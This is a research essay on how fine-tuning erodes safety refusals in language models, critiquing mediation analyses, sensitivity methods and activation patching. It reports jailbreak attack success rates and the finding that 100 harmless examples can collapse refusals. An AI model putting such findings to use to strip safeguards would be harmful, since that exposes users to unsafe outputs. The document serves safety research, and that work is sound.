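- If researchers ignore the update size, they give drift too much credit. Among runs on the same dataset, each extra unit of drift comes with about an extra unit of update, and therefore with nearly 15 points of ASR. The estimated indirect effect is close to 2 × 15 = 30 points, the entire loss.
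- If they compare only runs with updates of the same size, the two datasets produce the same drift. The estimated indirect effect is zero.

The update size is on both the direct path, because it affects the ASR in ways that bypass drift, and the indirect path, because it is how the dataset changes the drift. To find $Y(1,M(0))$, researchers would need a run in which the ASR responded to a large update while drift responded to a small one, but each run has only one update size. Statisticians call such a variable a *recanting witness*. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the name refers to a witness who first testifies that the variable blocks the treatment's effect and then retracts this for the path through the mediator. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser cite a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that natural effects cannot be worked out here without further assumptions,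 even when researchers have measured the confounder.

One such assumption is that the effects are linear and never depend on one another. Researchers could then include the update size when they predict the ASR but leave it out when they predict the drift, which would give the correct 20 points. Imai and colleagues discuss a general version, due to James Robins, in which the treatment's direct effect must be the same at every value of the mediator. They also quote critics who find it "very restrictive and unrealistic". It seems hard to defend for a neural network whose weights have changed throughout, because the effect of an altered activation may well depend on how the later layers now process it.

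Researchers can instead estimate an *interventional* indirect effect, which replaces each run's own drift with a random draw from the drift that similar runs show under one dataset or the other. They can estimate this effect despite a recanting witness, provided they measure the confounder. However, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) notes that interventional direct and indirect effects do not add up to the ordinary total effect.

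Miles raises the deeper objection that an interventional effect can be nonzero even when no individual case has an indirect effect. For example, harmful data might increase drift in half of all runs, where drift is harmless, while in the other half drift would weaken refusals but the data do not change it. Drift would then not mediate the damage in any run. But if researchers cannot tell the two kinds of run apart beforehand, drawing drift values at random will give some of the vulnerable runs the high drift of the others, and the average ASR will rise. The interventional effect is therefore a reasonable forecast of what would happen if someone changed the distribution of drift, but weaker evidence about how fine-tuning caused the damage.

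### A mediation analysis with six datasets

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) apply mediation analysis to drift and the loss of safety. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets: Alpaca, three specialist collections (engineering, law and cybersecurity) and two collections of harmful answers (LAT Harmful and CB Harmful). They then attacked each model with three automated methods that search for text likely to make it comply.

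To follow the models during training, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and used a stronger attack, which adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt instead of its words. Their measure of drift depends on the angle $\theta_t$ between the model's hidden activation vector at step $t$ and the one 50 steps earlier:

$$\text{drift}(t) = 1 - \cos\theta_t$$

The table below combines their ASRs with figures from the appendices of the earlier version, *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025). The vector-attack and drift columns are averages of the published values for the ten checkpoints. Toxicity is the average score an automatic classifier gave the dataset's text.

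| Fine-tuning data | ASR, three text attacks | ASR, vector attack | Drift × 1,000 | Prompt toxicity × 1,000 | Response toxicity × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 62.5% | – | – | – |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 65.8% | 1.10 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 60.9% | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Legal | 21.7% | 63.8% | 0.13 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 62.6% | 0.10 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| LAT Harmful | 42.5% | 69.3% | 2.74 | 29.2 | 16.2 |
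| CB Harmful | 61.7% | 69.8% | 4.18 | 32.8 | 20.3 |

The two harmful datasets clearly damaged safety, but the evidence on the other four is weak. The text-attack figures move in steps of 1.25 points, which implies 80 test prompts. The rise of 2.9 points for the legal and cybersecurity models therefore amounts to seven extra successes in 240 attempts. When the team asked 400 harmful questions without any attack, the attack success rate went from 17.0% to at most 17.75% for the models trained on these four datasets.

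To find out which features of the data were responsible, Pandey and colleagues then tested 13 features for a correlation with the ASR. They ran a mediation analysis on six of them, with the feature as the cause, drift as the mediator and the vector-attack ASR as the outcome. The type-token ratio in the table measures how varied the vocabulary is, by dividing the number of distinct words by the total number of words.

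| Feature | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect | Share mediated | Reported p, indirect | Reported p, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 93% | 0.0053 | 0.92 |
| Prompt length | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 | −0.01 | −0.60 | 99% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Prompt type-token ratio | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 105% | 0.12 | 0.92 |
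| Response toxicity | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 10% | <0.0002 | 0.59 |
| Response type-token ratio | −0.89 | 0.12 | −0.77 | 115% | 0.028 | 0.79 |

They conclude that toxic prompts make a model vulnerable mainly by increasing drift, whereas toxic responses do so directly.

The study by Pandey and colleagues does more than many papers, which plot an internal change against the ASR and leave the reader to infer the rest. It draws the assumed causal graph, separates direct from indirect effects and publishes the checkpoint values. Readers can therefore check the work closely, but the conclusion does not hold up well when they do.

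### Six data points

The dataset condition fails because nobody assigned toxicity at random. The datasets also differed in subject, style, answer length and how often examples were repeated. At the team's batch size of two, 500 steps go through the 500 legal examples twice but cover only 2% of Alpaca. The two harmful datasets have the most toxic prompts, and their responses are the longest, most toxic and least varied in vocabulary. Any feature that separates those two datasets from the other four will correlate with the ASR.

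Prompt toxicity and response toxicity are almost the same variable in these data. Their correlation across the six datasets, calculated from the published averages, is 0.97. It would be surprising if one of them worked 93% through drift and the other only 10%, and the arithmetic shows where the contrast comes from. Fitting the two regressions to six points, one average per dataset, reproduces the published effects. (The effects are in standard deviations. The 0.82 for prompt toxicity corresponds to only about three percentage points of ASR.)

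With so few data points, the split between direct and indirect effects depends on tiny differences. Response toxicity and drift correlate at 0.99, so the data contain almost no information about the effect of either one when the other is held constant. The reported direct effect of response toxicity, 0.84 with a p-value of 0.59, is therefore compatible with both no direct effect and a much larger one.

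The p-values for the indirect effects are misleading for a different reason. An indirect effect needs two links, from the feature to drift and from drift to the ASR. All six published p-values match those from a test of the first link alone, with six observations. The smallest indirect effect in the table, 0.10, has the smallest p-value because response toxicity predicts drift almost perfectly. For prompt toxicity, the same regressions give a p-value of about 0.25 for the link from drift to the ASR. The headline result therefore has good support for its claim that datasets with toxic prompts cause, or at least accompany, more drift, but weak support for its claim that drift affects the ASR.

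The earlier step, in which the team selected features by their correlation with the ASR, also has a sample size problem. The strongest correlation was 0.714, for response length, with a reported p-value of 0.00087. That p-value fits 18 observations, which would mean counting each of the six models three times, once for each text attack. But the three attacks on a model share the same fine-tuning data and training run, so there are only six independent observations. With six observations, a correlation of 0.714 has a p-value of about 0.11, and none of the 13 features reaches the correlation of roughly 0.81 needed to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

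Selecting features by significance also makes the later results look stronger than they are, because both steps used data from the same six models. The selection was not entirely consistent either, since the mediation analysis included prompt length, which had a p-value of 0.32, but left out response length, which had the strongest correlation.

Pandey and colleagues appear, rightly, not to have enlarged the sample in their mediation analysis by treating all 60 checkpoints as separate observations. Checkpoints from one run share data, a random seed and most of their training history, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent runs.

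### What the drift measure leaves out

Consistency is doubtful because a single number summarizes every change inside the model. The cosine formula gives the same value for a rotation along the refusal direction as for an equally large rotation that affects only vocabulary.

The number also measures how fast a model is changing rather than how far it has moved from the aligned model. In the last 50 steps, the Alpaca model drifted about 24 times as much as the LAT Harmful model, yet its ASR under the vector attack was 65%, compared with 70% for the LAT Harmful model. The harmful run had made most of its changes earlier, so its drift was small while its safety remained damaged. Testing whether activations leave a safe region would require measuring the distance from the aligned model instead.

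A mediator must also come after the exposure and before the outcome, which Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) describe as a minimal requirement in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*. Averaging drift and ASR over the same ten checkpoints breaks this requirement, because drift at step 450 cannot have affected ASR at step 50.

Positivity also fails, because no run combines harmful data with low drift. The lowest average drift with harmful data is 2.74, and the highest with any other data is 1.10 (both × 1,000). The regression fills this gap by linear extrapolation.

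The drift condition is no better supported, and the appendices report several possible common causes. The size of the LoRA matrices at the end of training correlates with average drift at 0.97. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell from 61.8 to 50.9 for the LAT Harmful model and to 44.6 for the CB Harmful model, but hardly moved for the others. This suggests a broader change than a loss of refusals. The average response was 374 tokens in CB Harmful and 46 in the legal data, so the models also learned very different answer formats. All of these differences result from the choice of dataset, so adding them to the regressions would not recover the natural effects. Six data points are also too few to support the extra terms.

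Pandey and colleagues report no sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how strong such a common cause must be to remove the indirect effect. A better test of their idea would rewrite only the answers in one dataset, producing versions that differ in toxicity but not in subject or length, and then train many models on each version with the same settings. Random assignment would then give a trustworthy estimate of how toxicity affects the ASR and drift. Whether drift mediates toxicity's effect on the ASR would still depend on the drift condition.

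## How much hidden confounding would overturn a mediation result?

Researchers cannot determine whether the drift condition holds by doing more fine-tuning runs, because a real effect of drift on ASR can produce the same data as a hidden common cause of both. They can still use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for all of an apparent indirect effect, and then judge whether such a cause is likely.

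### Why the records fit both explanations

Imai and colleagues start from the two regressions given earlier, which predict drift ($M$) and ASR ($Y$), and add one, listed first here, that predicts the ASR from the dataset ($A$) alone:

$$Y = \alpha_1 + \beta_1 A + \varepsilon_1, \qquad M = \alpha_2 + \beta_2 A + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = \alpha_3 + \beta_3 A + \gamma M + \varepsilon_3$$

Each error term $\varepsilon_j$ has standard deviation $\sigma_j$. If researchers choose each run's dataset by coin flip, they can estimate the first two regressions without bias and calculate $\tilde\rho$, the correlation between $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. This correlation is high if the runs that drifted unusually far for their dataset also became unusually unsafe for it.

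The third regression is the difficult one. Its error may correlate with the error in drift, and this correlation, $\rho = \text{Corr}(\varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_3)$, measures hidden confounding. Sequential ignorability implies that $\rho = 0$. Substituting the second equation into the third gives $\varepsilon_1 = \gamma\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$, and therefore:

$$\tilde\rho\,\sigma_1 = \gamma\sigma_2 + \rho\,\sigma_3, \qquad \sigma_3^2 = \sigma_1^2 - 2\gamma\tilde\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 + \gamma^2\sigma_2^2$$

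Researchers can estimate $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\tilde\rho$, but $\gamma$, $\rho$ and $\sigma_3$ remain unknown. Only two equations constrain these three unknowns, so for any $\rho$ between −1 and 1, some value of $\gamma$ fits the records perfectly. Imai and colleagues prove that, without the drift condition, even unlimited data would be compatible with an indirect effect of any size and either sign.

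Once researchers assume a value for $\rho$, however, they can solve for $\gamma$. Multiplying it by $\beta_2$ gives the indirect effect:

$$\delta(\rho) = \frac{\beta_2\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left\{\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}$$

At $\rho = 0$ this is the ordinary estimate. It falls to zero when $\rho = \tilde\rho$.

### A worked example

Suppose that harmful data raise drift by 0.8 and the ASR by 1.0, that both spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are 1, and that $\tilde\rho = 0.6$. One unit of ASR could stand for 10 percentage points. The direct effect is whatever remains of the total:

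| Assumed $\rho$ | Effect of one unit of drift, $\gamma$ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | −0.15 | 1.15 |

A team that assumes no confounding would report that drift mediates 48% of the damage. If $\rho$ is 0.6, drift mediates none of it, and if $\rho$ is 0.7, drift slightly reduces the damage. All five rows fit the same runs equally well.

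The tipping point of 0.6 is $\tilde\rho$, a correlation the team had already measured, so calculating it adds no evidence that drift matters. It only shows how strong a rival explanation would have to be to overturn the result. The team needs outside knowledge to decide whether such an explanation exists.

### Could the size of the weight update be strong enough?

A correlation between error terms is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues translate it into shares of variance. If a single hidden cause is responsible for the correlation, and it explains a share $R_M^2$ of the variance in $\varepsilon_2$ and a share $R_Y^2$ of the variance in $\varepsilon_3$, then:

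$$\rho^2 = R_M^2 \, R_Y^2$$

A $\rho$ of 0.6 requires that the share of leftover variance the hidden cause explains in drift, multiplied by the share it explains in ASR, equal 0.36. Leftover variance is the variation among runs on the same dataset. The hidden cause could explain 60% of it in both drift and ASR, or 90% in one and 40% in the other. If it explains less than 36% in either, it cannot reach the tipping point.

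The size of the weight update could plausibly be that strong a confounder. The size of the LoRA matrices correlated with drift at 0.97 across the six models Pandey and colleagues studied, so it explained 94% of the variance. If update size explained that much of the leftover drift, it would need to explain only 38% of the leftover ASR to overturn the result. This comparison is loose because the six models were trained on different datasets. Training settings can also change the ASR enormously, as Guo and colleagues found when they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. A tipping point of 0.6 is therefore not very reassuring for a study that pools runs with different settings. Fixing the settings removes much of this variation, but the percentages then refer to the variation that remains, and small differences in update size could still explain most of it.

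The direction of the confounding matters too. In the study of students' tolerance for the Ku Klux Klan, the estimated indirect effect was −0.51 on a seven-point scale, and $\rho$ would have had to reach −0.68 to remove it. Political conservatism, the likely confounder there, would produce a positive $\rho$, which would mean the true effect was even more negative than the estimate. In fine-tuning studies, however, it would take a positive $\rho$ to undo the result, and a larger update probably produces one by raising both drift and ASR.

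Some published results are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire-Related Changes*, a study of where Australian doctors work, reports indirect effects that fall to zero at a $\rho$ of about 0.10. A hidden cause that explained 10% of the leftover variance in both the mediator and the outcome would be enough to produce that $\rho$.

The method of Imai and colleagues covers only confounders that are already fixed when the dataset is chosen. It covers the learning rate, but not any part of the update size that results from the dataset, unless every effect is linear and constant.

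Percentages from different methods are not directly comparable. In *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, Zhang and Ding (2022) propose a "robustness value", the smallest share for which a confounder could reduce the estimate to zero while explaining at most that share of the variance in each of the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. If the dataset is randomly assigned, their formula gives about 52% for the example above, compared with 60% under the other method. The figures differ, even though the evidence is the same, because Zhang and Ding measure the confounder's share of the variance in ASR after accounting for observed drift as well as the dataset.

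### How much of the robustness comes from straight lines

Imai and colleagues also reanalysed the Klan data without the linear model, after splitting both concern about public order and tolerance into high and low. They divided students into 16 hypothetical types, according to whether their tolerance would be high or low under each combination of news report and level of concern. Their new sensitivity parameter was the largest difference in any type's share between high-concern and low-concern students who had watched the same report. A difference of only about two percentage points was enough to make the sign of the indirect effect uncertain. This parameter and the earlier one are on different scales, but Imai and colleagues take the contrast between the two results as a warning that much of the apparent robustness may have come from the linear model.

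Linear models are especially unsuitable for the ASR, which cannot go below 0% or above 100% and is often near one of those limits. Rene, Linero and Slate (2021), in *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data*, consider the linear method inapplicable to outcomes with many values at the ends of a range. They introduce a parameter $\lambda$, the part of the mediator's apparent effect that comes from confounding, and apply it on a log-odds scale so that predictions stay within the range. By default, they vary $\lambda$ up to the size of the apparent effect, because they expect that confounding will usually not dominate the causal effect. That default seems too favorable to drift as an explanation, since it stops where the effect of drift reaches zero and so excludes the possibility that drift is protective.

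### Correcting the estimate directly

The invented experiment with 200 runs shows how other methods work if we assume the researchers never recorded the learning rate. On harmful data, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 50% with high drift and 25% with low drift, and the learning rate caused the entire difference.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser describe hidden confounding with a *selection bias function*:

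$$t_a(m) = \mathbb{E}_a[Y(1,m) \mid \text{drift } m] - \mathbb{E}_a[Y(1,m) \mid \text{other drift}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over runs on dataset $a$ with the same recorded settings. The function compares the runs that had drift $m$ with those that did not, and gives the difference in ASR that would remain if all of them had harmful data and drift $m$. Without confounding, the answer is always zero. If $f_a(m)$ is the probability of drift $m$ on dataset $a$, the corrected ASR at each level of drift is:

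$$\mathbb{E}_1[Y \mid \text{drift } m] - t_1(m)\{1-f_1(m)\} + t_0(m)\{1-f_0(m)\}$$

In the example, drift has no effect, so $t$ is +25 points for high-drift runs on harmful data and −25 for low-drift ones. Assuming drift in the control runs was unrelated to the learning rate, $t_0(m)$ is zero. Since 60% of harmful-data runs had high drift, the corrected ASR is $50 - 25 \times 0.4 = 40$% at high drift and $25 + 25 \times 0.6 = 40$% at low drift, so the indirect effect disappears.

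In practice, researchers would not know $t$, so they would repeat the calculation for a range of plausible functions and report every result. The method allows for confounders that fine-tuning itself causes, including update size, which is a considerable advantage here. However, it requires drift to take a limited number of values and the model for its probabilities to be correct. It also requires a correct model for either the ASR or the choice of dataset, which researchers can ensure by choosing the dataset with a coin flip. The hardest requirement is choosing plausible values for $t_0(m)$, which concerns how control runs would have behaved if they had received harmful data.

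Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, make the choice somewhat easier by bounding the correction. For a randomised dataset, the correction at a given level of drift cannot exceed $\sqrt{v\chi}$. Here $v$ is the variance in expected outcomes due to the hidden cause, and $\chi$ measures how much the mix of hidden causes changes when we look only at runs with that drift. In the example, the learning rate gives the ASR a standard deviation of 20 points. High learning rates make up 75% of the high-drift runs on harmful data rather than the usual 50%, so $\chi$ is 0.25. The bound is $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ points, which is exactly the correction needed for those runs.

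### E-values

VanderWeele and Ding, in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*, define the *E-value* as the weakest association, expressed as a risk ratio, that a hidden confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to explain an effect away. The version for mediation builds on Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, who use two ratios:

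- $RR_{UY}$ is the largest factor by which the hidden cause can multiply the ASR among harmful-data runs with the same drift.
- $RR_{AU}$ is the largest factor by which some value of the hidden cause is more common on one dataset than on the other, among runs with the same drift.

Random assignment does not make the second ratio 1. If control data rarely cause high drift, the few control runs that do drift far may be mostly those with a high learning rate, so comparing runs with equal drift upsets the balance that the coin flip created. Together, the two ratios limit how far confounding can distort the estimated effect. The largest possible distortion, also a ratio, is:

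$$BF = \frac{RR_{AU} \times RR_{UY}}{RR_{AU} + RR_{UY} - 1}$$

Setting both ratios to the same value $E$ and the distortion to the estimated effect $RR$ gives $E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$. Ding and VanderWeele state only an upper limit for the indirect effect, but a team that blames drift needs a lower limit. The same argument gives one if $RR_{AU}$ measures how much more common a value of $U$ is on the control dataset.

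In the 200-run example, the ASR is 40% with harmful data, and the uncorrected estimate is that it would have been 30% had drift stayed at its control level. This gives a risk ratio of 1.33 and an E-value of 2.0. Both of the learning rate's associations exceed 2.0, since a high rate triples the ASR and, among low-drift runs, is four times as common with control data (50%) as with harmful data (12.5%).

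An E-value needs few inputs but is easy to over-interpret. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a German study of older workers, treats mediational E-values of 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men as relatively high. A factor of two is modest in fine-tuning, where switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning multiplied the ASR by 3.5 in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. E-values also depend on ratios rather than percentage points. An indirect effect that raises the ASR from 0.3% to 3% has an E-value of 19.5, while one that raises it from 60% to 90% has an E-value of only 2.4.

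### Problems that remain even without confounding

These methods treat the recorded drift as the true mediator, and Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser call the assumption of error-free measurement a major limitation of their work. If half of the variation in recorded drift among runs on the same dataset is random noise, a linear regression will estimate the indirect effect at only half its true size. A tipping point calculated from that estimate will be misleading even without a hidden common cause.

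A small number of runs makes the tipping point uncertain. With 20 runs, a measured $\tilde\rho$ of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.83. At the lower end, a confounder that explained 20% of the leftover variance in each variable would be enough to overturn the result. Researchers can account for this uncertainty by finding the value of $\rho$ at which the confidence interval for the indirect effect first includes zero. In the Klan study, that happens at −0.49, well before the tipping point of −0.68. But confidence intervals can be too narrow in small samples. In a simulation by Imai and colleagues with 50 observations, the nominal 95% intervals from their nonparametric method contained the true value only 82% of the time for one of the two indirect effects.

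Choosing the wrong variable as the mediator can even make a result look more robust. Suppose the same weight updates damage the output stage, which causes the loss of safety, and also produce harmless drift. If the damage and the drift are almost perfectly correlated, $\tilde\rho$ might be 0.95. A hidden cause would then have to explain 95% of the leftover variance in both drift and ASR. The damage to the output stage would do this, even though a hidden cause that strong sounds implausible.

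## What does swapping activations between the safe and the fine-tuned model show?

Researchers use sensitivity analysis when they can only observe a mediator. If they have both the aligned and the fine-tuned model, they can set the mediator themselves by copying an activation from one model into the other and running the rest of the network. Hidden common causes are then no longer a problem for those two models. However, this method can also produce impressive percentages that give almost no information about where fine-tuning damaged safety.

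### Copying a state from one model to the other

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to find out why two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B were better than the original at keeping track of entities in a text. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B was enough to bring it up to their level. The same procedure works for a loss of safety:

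1. Give the aligned model a harmful prompt and record its residual stream after layer $\ell$, at the position where it is about to produce the first word of its answer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. When it has finished layer $\ell$, overwrite its residual stream at that position with the recorded numbers.
3. Let the remaining layers run with their fine-tuned weights, and read off the refusal margin.

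This is the *restore* direction. In the *remove* direction, the fine-tuned model is the donor and the aligned model is the recipient, and researchers check whether refusal disappears. They usually report both results on a common scale:

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar m^{(\ell)} - \bar m^{\text{recipient}}}{\bar m^{\text{donor}} - \bar m^{\text{recipient}}}$$

Here $\bar m^{(\ell)}$ is the recipient's average margin after the patch, and the other two terms are the models' margins without the patch. An effect of 0 means the patch left the recipient's average margin unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it moved that margin to the donor's level.

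The restore effect is the natural indirect effect (50% in the earlier invented example) and the remove effect is the pure indirect effect (17%), both as shares of the total effect.

Guo and colleagues ask what a model needs in order to refuse, so they call the restore direction a test of sufficiency and the remove direction a test of necessity. If the question is instead what caused the loss of refusals, the restore direction tests necessity and the remove direction tests sufficiency.

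### Why hidden common causes drop out

In experiments on people, a mixed outcome such as $Y(1,M(0))$ never occurs on its own. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, propose a *crossover design* that tries to produce it. Each participant goes through two rounds. In the first, the experimenters assign a treatment at random and record the mediator and the outcome. In the second, they give the opposite treatment but force the mediator to its first-round value. For someone who started in the control group, the second outcome is $Y(1,M(0))$.

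The design relies on two demanding assumptions. *Consistency* here means that forcing the mediator to a value has the same effect as that value arising naturally. *No carry-over* means that the first round doesn't change how people respond in the second, but participants may judge the second treatment against the first. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls the no-carry-over assumption strong and suggests interviewing people again weeks later, which costs more.

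Setting the mediator is also difficult. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment on how people respond to unfair offers of money, in which researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. The participants must not notice the pulses, which are hard to aim precisely. Even perfectly aimed pulses could not recreate the activity that the same brain would have shown after a fair offer.

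Cross-model patching achieves what a crossover design is meant to achieve, without its difficulties. A network's weights don't change while it answers, so nothing carries over from one run to the next. Researchers can copy activations exactly, and the result holds for each prompt rather than only on average. They can also check the procedure by copying a model's own activations back into it, which should change nothing. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes this check.

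The learning rate, the size of the weight update and general forgetting all shaped the fine-tuned model. But they can no longer confound the comparison, because every run uses one of two finished sets of weights and the researchers choose the activation. A recanting witness (a variable that fine-tuning changes and that affects both the activation and the output) isn't a problem either, because patching directly computes $Y(1,M(0))$, the fine-tuned model's output when it is given the safe model's activation.

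If copying a 4,096-number activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned model restores a refusal, something in that activation matters, but it might not be the refusal direction or any other feature that a theory names. Researchers who credit a specific feature are still assuming that it caused the change.

The model receiving the activations must also be able to process the mixed state normally. When one position comes from the aligned model and the others from the fine-tuned one, the later layers receive a combination that neither model produces, and this mismatch may partly cause the output. Lee and colleagues tested a related concern by copying in the aligned model's state from a different, harmless prompt. Refusals stayed close to zero, so an aligned state is not enough unless it comes from a harmful request.

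Finally, as in any model comparison, the result applies only to the two models in question and not to other fine-tuning runs.

### One hundred harmless examples

Guo and colleagues combine patching with several other methods to argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks the output stage. They used two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested each in its standard version and in two versions with extra safety training, on 256 or roughly 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The ASRs come from the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues published:

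| Starting model | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The collapse did not depend on the team's method of safety training. A Llama model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, rather than by imitating refusals, went from 0% to 67% after 100 Alpaca examples.

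A few unusual examples in Alpaca were not solely responsible either. Earlier researchers had blamed *gradient conflict*, meaning that some harmless examples push the weights in a similar direction to harmful ones. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, these gave an ASR of 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave 61.8% for that model, but for the model with 10,000 safety examples, the low-conflict data did more damage than random data (70.6% against 63.4%). Safety can collapse without much gradient conflict, though conflict seems to affect the amount of damage.

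To locate the damage, they first measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each weight matrix. For harmful prompt $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to that matrix. The *sharpness* of the matrix is the average squared slope along its most sensitive direction $v$:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v \cdot g_i)^2$$

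Before the extra safety training, a single direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Safety training then reduced the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same matrix became only 1.2 times as sharp for science answers, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.

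The contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 is weaker evidence about the cause than its size suggests. The slope of a log-probability tends to be small when the answer is nearly certain and to steepen as the answer becomes less likely. Sharpness for refusals should therefore fall during safety training and rise once a model stops refusing, wherever the damage began. A skill that mostly survives should show a smaller rise. This effect doesn't easily explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last layer became sharper, so the location of the rise somewhat favours the output-stage account. However, the confidence intervals come from five estimates of sharpness, not five training runs.

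Next, they measured the refusal margin at every layer with the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at earlier layers into word scores the same way the model does at its final layer. They compared the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In the aligned model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

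This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erased the refusal signal. It also fits poorly with damage confined to the last layer, because if the compliance score rises earlier, earlier layers must already produce different states.

The patching experiment used the same two models. Copying the aligned model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the lost margin. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the aligned model turned that model's margin from positive to negative. Patches at earlier layers had smaller effects. Guo and colleagues conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

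They also found that safety was easy to recover. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without further training, starting the answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

Such fast recovery makes it unlikely that fine-tuning destroyed everything the model needs to refuse. It doesn't favour the output-stage account over the others, because ten examples could just as well reverse a rotation of the refusal direction. The prefix test needs a control with harmless requests, because a model that has just written "I'm sorry" may well continue with a refusal whether or not it has detected any harm.

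### Why the last-layer patch was almost bound to work

After its last layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream at the final position, then multiplies it by a matrix that produces a score for every word. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls this final state a *complete cut*, a place in the network through which the input's entire influence on the output must pass.

If two runs of a model differ only in their prompts, copying the whole state at a complete cut provably transfers exactly the total effect. Copying one layer's residual stream at every position, as in the earlier case, is another example.

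Between two models, this is only nearly true, because fine-tuning may also have changed the last two steps. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the final states of the aligned and fine-tuned models, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the functions that turn a final state into a refusal margin. The restore effect at the last layer is then:

$$\frac{R_1(h_0) - R_1(h_1)}{R_0(h_0) - R_1(h_1)}$$

If fine-tuning had not changed the last two steps, $R_1$ would equal $R_0$ and the effect would be exactly 100%. The measured effect of 96.9% therefore means that changes to those steps account for about 3% of the lost margin. This is a real finding, but none of the rival accounts attributes the damage to those steps.

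An invented 32-layer model shows why researchers can't identify the damaged layer from the number. The table gives the share of the margin that returns when they copy the aligned state at every position. In the second row, each layer does an equal share of the damage, and the shares add up.

| Where fine-tuning did its damage | Copy after layer 10 | Copy after layer 31 | Copy after layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
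| Layers 1–10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equally in all 32 layers | 31% | 97% | 100% |
| Layer 32 only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the same in every row. A drifting refusal direction, a stronger persona and a return to the pre-trained state would each alter the final state, so replacing that state would undo the effect of any of them. Each account therefore predicts the 96.9% result.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) points out that patching enough neurons from a safer model will always restore safe behaviour, so restoring it with a small set is more informative. In that study, patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total in three models, recovered over 90% of the safety performance. The study compared these neurons with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer.

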